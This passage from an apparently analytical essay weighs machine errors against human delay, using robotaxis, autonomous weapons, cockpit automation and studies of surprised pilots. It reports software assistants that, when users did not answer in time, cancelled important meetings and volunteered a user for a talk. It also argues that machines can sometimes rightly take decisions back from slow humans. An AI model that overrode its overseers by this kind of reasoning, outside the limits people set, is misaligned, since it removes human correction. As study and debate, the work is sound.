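Advocates now support this argument with death counts. As of March 2026, the *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard* showed that 135 people had died on the roads of Washington, DC, since approval of robotaxis there stalled. Most of them would have died even with robotaxis, because a new taxi service accounts for only a small share of traffic. If robotaxis had driven 2% of all miles and prevented 90% of the deaths on those miles, they would have saved two or three of the 135. The dashboard also shows that road deaths in the city fell from 52 in 2024 to an estimated 25 in 2025, without any robotaxi service.

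The evidence on the worst crashes is encouraging but thin. By March 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers, according to the Cato Institute's *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, which acknowledges that the counts are small. In one of Waymo's own comparisons, its cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 38, a 92% reduction. Koopman wrote in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* in 2026 that no company yet had enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths.

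Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, also objects to judging the cars by total harm alone. He imagines that driverless cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every remaining victim is a child on a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public would reject this, and thinks they would be right to. He proposes that the cars must meet several requirements at once, including that they don't shift a large amount of risk onto any identifiable group of road users.

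Both sides of the debate compare driverless cars to drugs in trials. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who notes that researchers stop a drug trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, and a critic who thinks regulators would have halted any drug trial with as many deaths as driverless cars have caused. But people die in many drug trials, and the important question is whether more of them die with the drug than without it. The analogy therefore supports counting the harm caused by human drivers as well as by driverless cars.

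A car's good average performance also doesn't show who should decide in a novel situation, so it might make sense both to allow the car on the road and to have it ask for help.

### When speed helps

The military case for speed draws on John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. A side that completes the loop faster can force its opponent to keep starting again. Beakley, in *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, traces the idea to Boyd's attempt to explain why US and North Korean pilots differed so much in their success in air combat. The loop now underlies the Pentagon's plans for joint command, according to *Colonel John Boyd’s Thoughts on Disruption*.

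Critics think people have applied Boyd's OODA loop too widely. French and Lindsay cite the military analyst Jim Storr for the view that it fits settings such as air-to-air combat but not fighting in cities, where many levels of command decide at the same time and a quick bad decision isn't always better than a late one. Cavanaugh (2021) argues in *The Weakness of OODA* that it makes commanders aim for speed and overlook their other options. Boyd's defenders answer in the Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* that the critics have attacked a four-step summary and ignored his fuller version.

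Whoever is right about Boyd, a dogfight is unusual because the opponent sets the deadline, so being a second faster than the other pilot helps however fast both are. A robotaxi at the edge of a flooded road has no opponent. If it has stopped safely and nobody is waiting behind it, an answer after two seconds is no more useful than one after twenty.

### Urgency that rivals create

Hill and Gerras answer the suggestion to slow down by pointing out that war has opponents. In *Beyond Belief*, the last essay of their series, they quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They expect Russia and China to automate regardless of what the United States does. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations, and their rulers have reason to fear their own soldiers.

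If two navies each have a person approve every shot, and approval takes 30 seconds, neither is at a disadvantage. If one then lets its machines fire at once, the other will lose most exchanges unless it does the same. Once both have automated, neither has gained a speed advantage, and both have lost the human check. At every stage, each navy would do worse by waiting than by firing at once, but the two navies created that pressure themselves. An agreement could in principle restore the 30 seconds for human approval, whereas no agreement could have given the car in Santa Monica more time to brake.

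Hill and Gerras doubt that arms control would stop these weapons, but they think it could still prevent a costly and destabilizing race. They also argue that the United States must build such weapons to have any influence in the negotiations. Their position is consistent if America's rivals will automate regardless, but if those rivals are partly reacting to American plans, building the weapons would encourage them to automate and make the American need for such weapons more urgent.

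### When correction comes too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew the opposite lesson from the speed of machines. He warned that people may be too slow to control a machine effectively, even if they could eventually understand everything it does, because it may have finished before they see that something is wrong. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt in time should first be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

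Hill and Gerras worry that a slow person will spoil a good machine decision, whereas Wiener worried about people being too slow to stop a bad one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft that the system had mistaken for Iraqi rockets. The soldiers could veto the launch but, according to the account that French and Lindsay cite, were unwilling to overrule what they saw as the computer's quicker and better judgment.

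Wiener's remedy is to check the machine in advance, which is hardest for novel situations because nobody knows what to check. When such a situation also leaves no time for a person to step in, the machine's decision becomes more necessary, but also more dangerous because neither advance checks nor human intervention works.

All four claims in the reply can therefore be true while a person remains the better choice. Defenders of the machine still have to count its errors in the same situations, rather than assume it is right when they compare it with a person who decides late.

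Hill and Gerras accept part of this obligation by calling for fair tests of military AI against human experts in simulated battles with a lot of uncertainty. But they also call AI that surpasses human judgment in war inevitable, and would accept that it can't beat the best people only after failed efforts that would probably take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Early results have been mixed. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that a planning system called Donovan lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. Newer systems may well do better, but to address the objection, a test would have to include situations the developers had not prepared them for.

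## How to weigh an error against a delay

To compare a machine that decides at once with a person who decides later, you have to put errors and delays on one scale. Suppose the machine errs with probability *p* and the person with probability *q*. An error causes a loss *L*, in whatever unit suits the case, and leaving the decision unmade for a time *t* causes a loss *W*(*t*).

### The break-even wait

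If the machine acts now, the expected cost is *pL*. If a person decides after a time *t*, it is *qL* + *W*(*t*). Acting now is therefore better when

(*p* − *q*)*L* < *W*(*t*)

The left side is the value of the person's better judgment, and the right side is the price of waiting for it.

In an invented example, an error does 100 units of harm, each second of delay does 0.5 units, and the machine errs 10% of the time and the person 2%. Letting the person decide prevents 8 units of harm on average, which is as much as a 16-second delay causes. The person should therefore decide only if they can do so in less than 16 seconds.

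If the situation is novel and *p* rises to 0.40, the person's judgment is worth 38 and the break-even wait becomes 76 seconds. The objector is right that novelty can be a strong reason to wait, but only up to that limit. A person who needs two minutes is a worse choice here than a machine that errs four times in ten. The result also assumes that novelty doesn't make the person more likely to err. If it raises *q* to 0.30, the break-even wait drops to 20 seconds, close to its original value.

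A fallback, such as slowing down, changes the loss from waiting. Suppose that slowing down adds a loss of 1 immediately but halves the loss from waiting to 0.25 per second. With *p* back at 0.10, waiting is now worthwhile until 1 + 0.25*t* reaches 8, which takes 28 seconds. The fallback reduces the total loss only if the wait lasts more than four seconds, so if the person nearly always answers within three, the machine should not use it.

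Engineers usually add a penalty for delay to the penalty for error, according to *Reward-Rate Maximization in Sequential Identification under a Stochastic Deadline* (Dayanik and Yu, 2013). Psychologists and neuroscientists often use the reward earned per unit of time instead. The sum suits one car with one question, but the reward rate may suit a remote worker better, because the next car in the queue has to wait while the worker answers.

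### When the answer may never come

A machine that asks for help usually doesn't know when, or whether, the answer will arrive. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002) describes how Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe encountered this problem in an office. In 2000 their research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants, each named Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found volunteers to give talks.

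The first version learned from each user's past choices what the user would do, and also when the user would want to be asked. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room for nothing. The researchers then added a time limit. If the user had not replied within five minutes, Friday decided by itself. This helped, but some of the results were dramatic:

- One Friday reached the time limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
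- Another cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its examples.
- A third volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.
- A fourth postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

A fixed time limit treats every decision as if *L* and the harm from waiting were always the same. Cancelling on the division director is a much worse mistake than ordering the wrong lunch, so avoiding it justifies a longer wait. The 50 postponements had a different cause. Each did little harm, and the software never added up the total.

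Scerri and his colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a calculation over sequences of handovers. They write H(5)A, for example, for asking the human, waiting up to five minutes, and then letting the agent (the software) decide. If the value of the person's decision is *H* and that of the machine's is *M*, and both stay constant over time, the expected utility of asking and then taking the decision back at time *T* is

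*EU* = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) [*H* − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − *F*(*T*)] [*M* − *W*(*T*)]

Here *f*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time *t*, and *F*(*T*) is the probability that it has arrived by *T*. The integral covers cases where the person answers in time. The other term covers cases where the machine has to decide, after incurring the loss from the whole wait.

A machine can greatly reduce the expected loss by taking a decision back when the person it asked is slow to answer. In an example with the first set of numbers, the person answers after 2 seconds nine times out of ten and after 100 seconds otherwise. The expected loss is 10 if the machine acts at once, 7.9 if it waits however long the answer takes, and 3.85 if it asks but takes the decision back after 3 seconds without an answer.

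In the model, a machine should stop waiting for a person's answer once the expected loss from waiting further exceeds the value of the person's better judgment. This is the break-even rule with an expected wait in place of a known one. If the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of an answer in the next minute never changes, the case for waiting is the same after an hour as it was at the start so, oddly, a machine that was right to ask should wait forever.

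The harm from a real delay seldom grows at a steady rate. In the office, each extra minute did more harm than the last as more people sat waiting, so for most decisions the best sequence ended with the software deciding. A remote worker who normally replies in ten seconds but has said nothing for a minute may never have received the question.

The software could also allow more time for a reply, for instance by postponing a meeting for 15 minutes. This is most useful when the chance of a prompt reply is moderate. If the chance is very low, the extra time brings no answer, and if it is very high, the answer would have come anyway. The final version in effect limited postponements of the same meeting to three.

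Scerri and colleagues also show that no single sequence is best in every situation. Their users took about five minutes to reply at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to say whether they would give a talk. Over seven months, the software monitored nearly 700 meetings and, for most users, made at least half of the postponements on its own. Its designers considered its choices sensible.

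For meetings, they assumed that users' answers were always correct, which sets *q* to zero. That is reasonable when asking people whether they will attend their own meeting. It would have been a bad assumption for the worker in Novi, who wrongly told a robotaxi that the school bus in front of it had no active signals.

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) want to apply such models to agents built on language models. They think the models would have to account for uncertain results from the agent's tools, whether an action is reversible, and whether a person is available. They also warn that passing a decision to someone who lacks the context, time or expertise to make it doesn't work. In the formula, such a person has a high *q*, so the machine accepts the delay for very little benefit.

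### Braking for a driver who hasn't

Control can also pass from a slow person to a machine. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a driver who has not braked although the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply. A computer could sound a warning or apply the brakes itself.

In their notation, U means that the situation is unsafe and S that it is safe. A means that the driver is taking action, here braking, and NA that the driver is not. The same letters in quotation marks stand for the computer's judgments of these facts. P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer judges the situation unsafe when it is unsafe, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it judges that the driver is not acting when the driver is not. P(IA|warning) is the probability that a driver who hears a warning initiates action that prevents the accident.

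When the situation is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing, automatic braking prevents an accident with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

and a warning prevents one with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Multiplying the first two terms assumes that the computer's two kinds of mistake are independent. The third term can't be more than 1, so a warning never prevents more of these accidents than braking does. If the three probabilities are, say, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.70, braking prevents 94% of these accidents and a warning prevents 66%.

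A false intervention is an unnecessary automatic action, such as braking for an obstacle that isn't there. If the situation is safe and the driver is rightly doing nothing, its probability is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), the chance that the computer judges the situation unsafe times the chance that it correctly detects that the driver isn't acting. A false warning is equally likely but less harmful. It annoys drivers and may lead them to distrust the system, while false braking may get the car hit from behind.

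Even a small P("U"|S), the chance of a false alarm in a safe moment, can matter because safe moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose the car makes a million checks, of which ten occur when there is danger and the driver is inattentive, and nearly all the rest occur when it is safe. With P("U"|S) at 0.001, the car will prevent about nine accidents and brake falsely about 990 times. Automatic braking is worthwhile here only if an accident is more than about 105 times as bad as a false braking.

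The computer can reduce P("U"|S) by judging as late as possible, when it has more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Suppose waiting a little longer cuts P("U"|S) to 0.0002 and P(IA|warning) to 0.40. The brakes still prevent 94% of the accidents, provided there is room left to stop, with a fifth as many false interventions as before. The warning prevents only 38% of the accidents. A designer who wants to keep the person in charge therefore has to make the machine warn early, when it is more often wrong.

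Inagaki and Sheridan also analyze a driver who starts to change lanes as a faster car comes up from behind. The computer could briefly ignore the driver's steering, which they call hard protection, or it could stiffen the wheel so that a driver who is sure can still turn it. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but when the computer is wrong, it blocks a safe lane change. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept hard protection, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

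These probabilities apply to hazards that the computer can recognize. If an object in the road is unlike anything the designers prepared the computer for, P("U"|U) may be close to zero, and then neither the warning nor the brakes will help.

### One second before the decision speed

In some decisions, who should be in charge changes within seconds. Inagaki modeled a pilot who gets an engine-failure alert while accelerating down the runway. Under the standard rule, the pilot should abort if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. Pilots calculate V1 for each takeoff from the aircraft's weight, runway length and other conditions.

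The rule is simple, but pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what is going on, decide, and begin to close the throttles. The alert may be false. A burst tire or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and a pilot may be unable to say whether the alert is right. Inagaki's model includes all this, together with costs for wrong and late decisions that vary with the situation. From the expected loss after an alert, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the automation should always hold the authority:

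- When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- When it is almost at V1, and the pilot may hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed, the computer should decide.
- In between, the choice depends on the situation.

The break-even rule helps explain this. Far below V1 there is plenty of runway left, so the pilot can check whether the alert is real with little added risk. Near V1 the risk of waiting rises steeply, because a pilot who hesitates and then aborts may run off the end of the runway. If the aircraft gains four knots every second, an alert four knots below V1 leaves one second for everything the pilot has to do.

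An "engine failure" message means "abort" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. Inagaki showed that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display told them directly to go or abort. But in later experiments, he and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with this display alone than when pilot and computer traded authority.

Engine failures are rare but familiar, because airlines rehearse them. In a new kind of situation, the computer would also have trouble knowing what was happening, so the case for letting it decide in the last second would be weaker.

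### When another look is worth the time

A machine could get more information by asking a person, taking another camera image, or creeping forward for a better view. The value of the information is how much it reduces the expected loss from the decision, and it is worth getting if that reduction exceeds the expected loss from the delay.

The expected loss from acting immediately limits how long a machine should wait for advice. If a machine errs 10% of the time and each error causes a loss of 100, its expected loss is 10, and even an infallible adviser can't reduce that loss by more than 10. If delay adds a loss of 0.5 per second, no answer is worth waiting more than 20 seconds for.

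An imperfect answer has value only if it might change the decision. Suppose a machine is 90% sure it should go rather than stop, and either mistake causes a loss of 100. It consults an adviser who is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of its own. If the adviser says "stop", the probability that stopping is right rises from 10% to only 31%. The machine should still go, so the answer has no value. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, "stop" raises the probability to 68%, and the machine should stop. Consulting this adviser reduces the expected loss from 10 to 5, which is worth a wait of ten seconds.

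The result changes if stopping wrongly does little harm, say 5 units, compared with 100 for going wrongly. The machine should then stop unless somebody gives it a reason to go. The adviser who is right 80% of the time can now provide one, and it is worth waiting about three seconds for their answer.

A machine that must make a fixed number of observations before deciding will often have seen enough well before the last one. The statistician Abraham Wald devised an alternative, described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). After each observation, the machine calculates how many times more probable the evidence so far would be if there were a hazard than if there were none. It concludes that there is a hazard if this ratio is above an upper threshold, and that there is none if the ratio is below a lower threshold. Otherwise it makes another observation.

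*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives an example of how many looks this saves. Each look points to the right answer two times out of three. If you fix the number of looks in advance, you need 23 to keep the error rate below 5%. If you instead stop as soon as one answer is five looks ahead of the other, you need about 14 looks on average and are wrong 3% of the time. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer looks on average, whichever answer is true.

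The notes also cover sunk costs. Another look can be worth taking even if you have already lost more by looking than you would have lost through an error. You can't recover that loss either way, so only what you would lose by looking again counts.

Wald's test has no deadline, so an unlucky series of observations can make it run for a long time. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu add a deadline, whose timing may be uncertain. They prove that the decider should require less and less evidence as time passes, and in the end choose whichever answer has more support. A machine or person that requires the same confidence until the last second is therefore making a mistake.

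Their proof requires that missing the deadline be at least half as bad as an error. A blind guess between two options is wrong half the time, so on average it does half the harm of an error. If missing the deadline does less harm than that, the machine may do better to let it pass than to guess. A robotaxi that has stopped somewhere harmless is in this position, but a pilot approaching V1 isn't.

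### Decisions that nobody can guarantee in time

Setting a deadline doesn't ensure that anyone will meet it. In *Buridan's Principle* (2012), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues mathematically that if a choice between separate options depends on a continuously varying quantity, there is no way to guarantee that it will be made within a fixed time. The principle is named after Buridan's ass, which starves halfway between two equal bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

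Lamport's main example is a driver who stops at a railway crossing without a barrier and has to decide whether to cross or wait. A driver who arrives long before the train will be on the far side of the track when it comes, and one who arrives after it will be on the near side. Lamport assumes that the car's position when the train comes depends continuously on when the driver arrived, as physical processes generally do. The position then can't jump from the far side to the near side as the arrival time gets later, so some arrival times must put the car on the track. To the driver, this would feel like dithering between the brake and the accelerator.

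A rule to stop when undecided doesn't solve the problem, because the driver then has to decide whether they are undecided, and the same argument applies to that decision. Randomness doesn't help either, since a random nudge is as likely to push the driver into indecision as out of it.

The principle applies to people and machines alike, so it gives neither side an advantage. It also can't be used to predict how often such failures happen, and Lamport says nobody knows whether indecision of this kind causes a crossing accident once a year or once in an eon. Computer engineers ran into the same problem when their circuits had to detect whether a signal had arrived before or after a certain instant. In practice, they solved it by allowing a little more time, because the chance that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially. If that chance halves every microsecond, it is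 about one in a thousand after 10 microseconds and one in a quadrillion after 50.

Lamport's other driving example is more useful to a designer. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road has to pass it on the left or the right. At constant speed, some starting positions lead to a crash. But the driver can slow down more the closer the car's path comes to the tree, and even stop in front of it. Choosing a side may still take a long time, but the car never hits the tree. This works because the driver can slow down by any amount and can start before choosing a side. A fallback that starts early and gradually is therefore safer than one that starts only after the machine has decided it needs help.

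### When nobody knows *p*

An objector can accept all of this and still refuse to let the machine act, on the grounds that nobody knows *p* in a novel situation. Testing can't reveal *p*, since even a million error-free trials provide no evidence about a kind of situation that never came up in them.

If you don't know *p* but can say how likely each of its possible values is, you can use the average to find the break-even wait, because the expected loss is proportional to *p*. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.75. The average is 0.40, so the break-even wait is 76 seconds, the same as if you knew that *p* was 0.40. The spread matters more for a fleet of identical cars, because if one has the high error rate, they all do.

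In a new kind of situation, though, there may be no good reason to consider the two values equally likely, or to pick those two values at all. The objector can then use worst-case reasoning and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table shows the longest wait this justifies, with *L* at 100 as before.

| Assumption | Longest justified wait |
|---|---|
| *p* is 0.10, *q* is 0.02, waiting costs 0.5 per second | 16 seconds |
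| *p* could be as high as 1 | 196 seconds |
| *p* could be as high as 1, and *q* as high as 0.30 | 140 seconds |
| *p* and *q* could both be as high as 1 | none |
| *p* could be as high as 1, and waiting could cost 5 per second | about 20 seconds |

Assuming the worst about the machine lengthens the justified wait about twelvefold, but the wait remains finite because the machine's error rate can't exceed 100%. If we also assume the worst about the person, both are certain to err and the person takes longer, so the machine should act at once. Nobody would design a system on that basis, but it shows that worst-case reasoning alone doesn't favor people. The objector must add that the maximum error rate in a novel situation is much lower for a person than for a machine. Our long experience of other people gives some support for this claim.

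The harm from waiting can also be unknown. A car that fails to recognize an ambulance will use far too low a figure for the harm of standing still. This is why the wait in the last row of the table drops to about 20 seconds, even though that row assumes the machine is always wrong.

Worst-case reasoning also ignores how likely the worst case is. It would have the machine wait more than three minutes because its error rate could conceivably be 100%, even if all the evidence pointed to 1%. It makes most sense when there is no evidence about the error rate, which is the situation the objector has in mind.

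Scerri and colleagues gave the office assistants something close to a worst-case rule by letting users forbid certain actions, even when the expected-utility calculation favoured them. Some users ruled out moving any meeting to lunchtime, and others ruled out decisions without their approval in particular circumstances. If every action open to the software in some state is forbidden, it must avoid that state and any earlier action that might lead there. So if a designer bans all unapproved action in novel situations, the machine may be unable to begin many ordinary tasks safely, because any of them could lead to a novel situation.

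### Harm that can't be undone

A correctable error does less harm than a permanent one. If the harm from a permanent error is set at 1,000 rather than 100, the break-even wait in the first example grows from 16 seconds to 160. A machine therefore has good reason to wait longer before deleting a company's records than before rearranging them.

It is also a reason to look for a reversible version of the same action. A software agent could move the records to a holding folder instead of deleting them. If the harm from a mistake is then only 10, the break-even wait is less than two seconds, and the agent might as well go ahead. The person can check the folder later, when there is no hurry.

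The formula is useful only if *L* is finite, even when an error could kill someone. Some people would object that no finite number can represent a death. But if *L* were infinite and the loss from waiting were finite, the machine would have to wait without limit for a person who is only slightly more reliable. If waiting could also kill someone, both sides would be infinite and the formula couldn't be used to choose between them.

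When acting wrongly and waiting too long lead to the same permanent harm, there is a way around this. Let *m* be the probability that the person misses the deadline, in which case the harm is certain. The machine's expected cost is *pL*. The person's is *mL* + (1 − *m*)*qL*. Every term contains *L*, so it cancels, and the machine should act when

*p* < *q* + *m*(1 − *q*)

The size of the harm doesn't affect who should decide. If the machine's chance of error (*p*) is 0.10 and the chance of error for a person who decides in time (*q*) is 0.02, the machine should act when the person has more than about an 8% chance of being late. If novelty raises *p* to 0.40, that threshold rises to 39%. In the Santa Monica collision, the child was already in front of the car, so a remote worker's chance of being late would have been 100%.

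## Whether people handle surprises better than machines

The break-even rule needs an error rate for the machine, *p*, and one for the person, *q*. The objection assumes that *q* is lower than *p* in a novel situation. Whether it is depends heavily on how much time the person has. An engineer may have a month to work on a problem nobody has ever solved, while an airline pilot may have only seconds to respond to an emergency that she has rehearsed for years but doesn't expect at that moment. People owe much of their reputation for ingenuity to cases like the engineer's, but many of the disputed decisions are more like the pilot's.

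### Pilots who knew what was coming

Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came in the form airlines use for training. When the same emergencies came in forms the pilots had not practiced, they often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* reports that surprised pilots also responded more slowly. They knew the right procedures but had trouble recognizing which one the situation called for.

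Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) isolated the effect of surprise more carefully in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. In a stall, the wings lose lift, and the pilot should first push the nose down. Twenty airline pilots practiced recovering from four stalls and four other upsets. Each then faced one more stall scenario twice, in an order that varied between pilots. In one test, they knew the stall would happen at a certain landmark. In the other, they believed a separate experiment on spatial illusions had begun, and the stall came while they were rating their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles.

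| | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Disengaged the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down enough, without pulling up too soon | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

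No pilot met more of the four criteria when surprised, and 14 met fewer. Surprise raised both the error rate and the delay. If failing to push the nose down first counts as an error, *q* rose from 20% to 70%. But every pilot recovered safely, so these errors were not the kind that causes a crash. Some of the extra two seconds came from pilots having to look up from the sickness scale. On the other hand, the pilots had practiced stalls earlier in the same session, and a pilot who last practiced them months ago may well do worse.

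A later experiment, reported in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), complicates the explanation. It distinguished surprise, a mismatch with what someone expects, from startle, the bodily reaction to something sudden and threatening. Twenty-six pilots flew through events such as a lightning strike, a blank main display and cargo sliding towards the tail, while pressing a button to classify spoken numbers as odd or even. Pilots who reported more startle answered more slowly, but surprise had no significant effect. However, the button task measures spare mental capacity, and a pilot might classify numbers at normal speed while choosing the wrong recovery.

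Training can probably reduce the problem. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that early results from another study suggested that varied, unpredictable practice helps pilots a great deal with surprises. But all of this research uses emergencies that somebody had thought of. It shows that people perform worse when a familiar emergency arrives unannounced, but provides little evidence about how they handle new kinds of events.

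### Half a minute over New York

On 15 January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 soon after it left LaGuardia airport in New York. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The crew had no suitable procedure, because Airbus had designed its checklist for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet and the aircraft never climbed above about 3,060. The pilots ran out of time before they reached the part about landing on water.

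The NTSB used simulators to find out whether the aircraft could have reached an airport. Pilots who turned back immediately landed safely in 8 of 15 attempts. In another attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand the failure and choose a response. That attempt was unsuccessful. The pilots in the 8 successful attempts had been fully briefed beforehand, so those results show what was possible without having to work out what was wrong and what to do. A single delayed attempt is weak evidence, but a separate calculation is consistent with it.

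Atkins (2010), in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, gave the recorded flight data to a planning program that her group had written several years before the accident. The program took less than a second to find a glide path to a runway. For a glide starting 4 seconds after the aircraft's highest point, it found a path to the LaGuardia runway with the best wind. At 8 seconds, the best runway within reach had a tailwind. At 12 seconds, the aircraft could barely reach a runway with a crosswind, and at 16 the program found no path. By the NTSB's timings, the highest point came about 19 seconds after the birds hit, so the last chance to turn back was roughly half a minute after the strike. About a minute after the strike, Sullenberger told the controller that they were "unable" to return.

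The program would therefore have determined whether the plane could reach a runway sooner than any crew could. But it had no model of the river, so it couldn't have suggested a place to land once the runways were out of reach. Sullenberger considered the river even though nobody had programmed it as an option. He later explained that turning towards LaGuardia would have been irrevocable, so he had to be sure of reaching it. That was reasonable, since even the pilots who turned at once failed in nearly half of their attempts, and a plane that fell short could have crashed into the city. Atkins proposed that the program suggest a path for the pilot to accept or reject, which would have helped only if the pilot answered within seconds.

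Four weeks later, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 faced an unexpected stall near Buffalo, New York. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* recounts that they pulled the nose up, overriding an automatic safety system meant to lower it. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died. The Hudson landing is better known, but a fair estimate of how pilots handle surprises has to include both flights.

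### Taking back the wheel

Pilots are at least at the controls when something goes wrong, while a person whose car has been driving itself may be reading. Surprise slows even ordinary drivers. Green (2000), in *"How Long Does It Take to Stop?"*, estimated that people start braking after about 0.7 seconds when they expect to brake and about 1.5 seconds when they don't.

Taking over from automation usually takes longer. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, although the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, so an average over repeated trials understates how long a first takeover takes.

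Takeover times vary partly because some situations are more urgent than others. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take control at 70 mph when nothing was wrong. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and in the longest case the car would have covered half a mile. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared warnings given five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers given the shorter warning acted sooner but generally made worse decisions.

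Drivers also need time to regain control after they take the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), they took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after a handover. A designer may reasonably rely on the driver if the car can give a minute's notice, but with only three seconds, the car has to handle the surprise itself, even if the manual assigns responsibility to the driver.

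### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a human backup will often be a poor one. Designers consider operators unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including dealing with situations the designers didn't foresee. Automating the other tasks also removes most of what would prepare operators for those situations.

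Skills fade without use, so someone who has mostly watched a machine will be clumsy when they take over. They will also understand the situation less well, because a person who controls a process continuously knows its recent history, while someone monitoring it has to reconstruct that history. Research on vigilance has shown that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. And a good automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the controller reaches its limits, and the operator then has to take over a system already in serious trouble.

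Bainbridge noticed that written procedures don't solve this, because they can't cover every possibility. The operator has to fill in the gaps, and it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Simulators help operators prepare for known faults but can't reproduce unknown ones. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

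In her argument, *q* depends on the machine. Suppose engineers improve an autonomous system until it needs help once a year instead of once a day. Its operator now gets almost no practice, and the one remaining case is probably harder than the ones the engineers have dealt with. The operator's error rate in that case may be much higher than it was before the improvement, even though the system as a whole is safer.

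*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* reports that fatal aviation accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in a recent five-year period. It credits training, although better aircraft and automation must also have contributed. Bainbridge's ironies undermine any plan that assumes the standby person will perform as well as somebody who does the job every day, but given this safety record, they don't show that automation was a mistake.

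In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the US aviation regulator, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) expect the remaining surprises to become rarer and stranger as automation improves. They think such events need flexible human problem-solving, because nobody can train for all of them or write a rule for each. That establishes a need for flexibility, but not that pilots can supply enough of it in time, and the simulator results are not very reassuring.

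### Petrov and the *Vincennes*

The best-known example of a person correcting a machine comes from the night of 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning center near Moscow when its computers reported an American missile launch, and then four more. They gave the alert the highest possible reliability rating. Petrov reported a false alarm. In BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov: The Man Who May Have Saved the World* (2013), he recalls being unsure until 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

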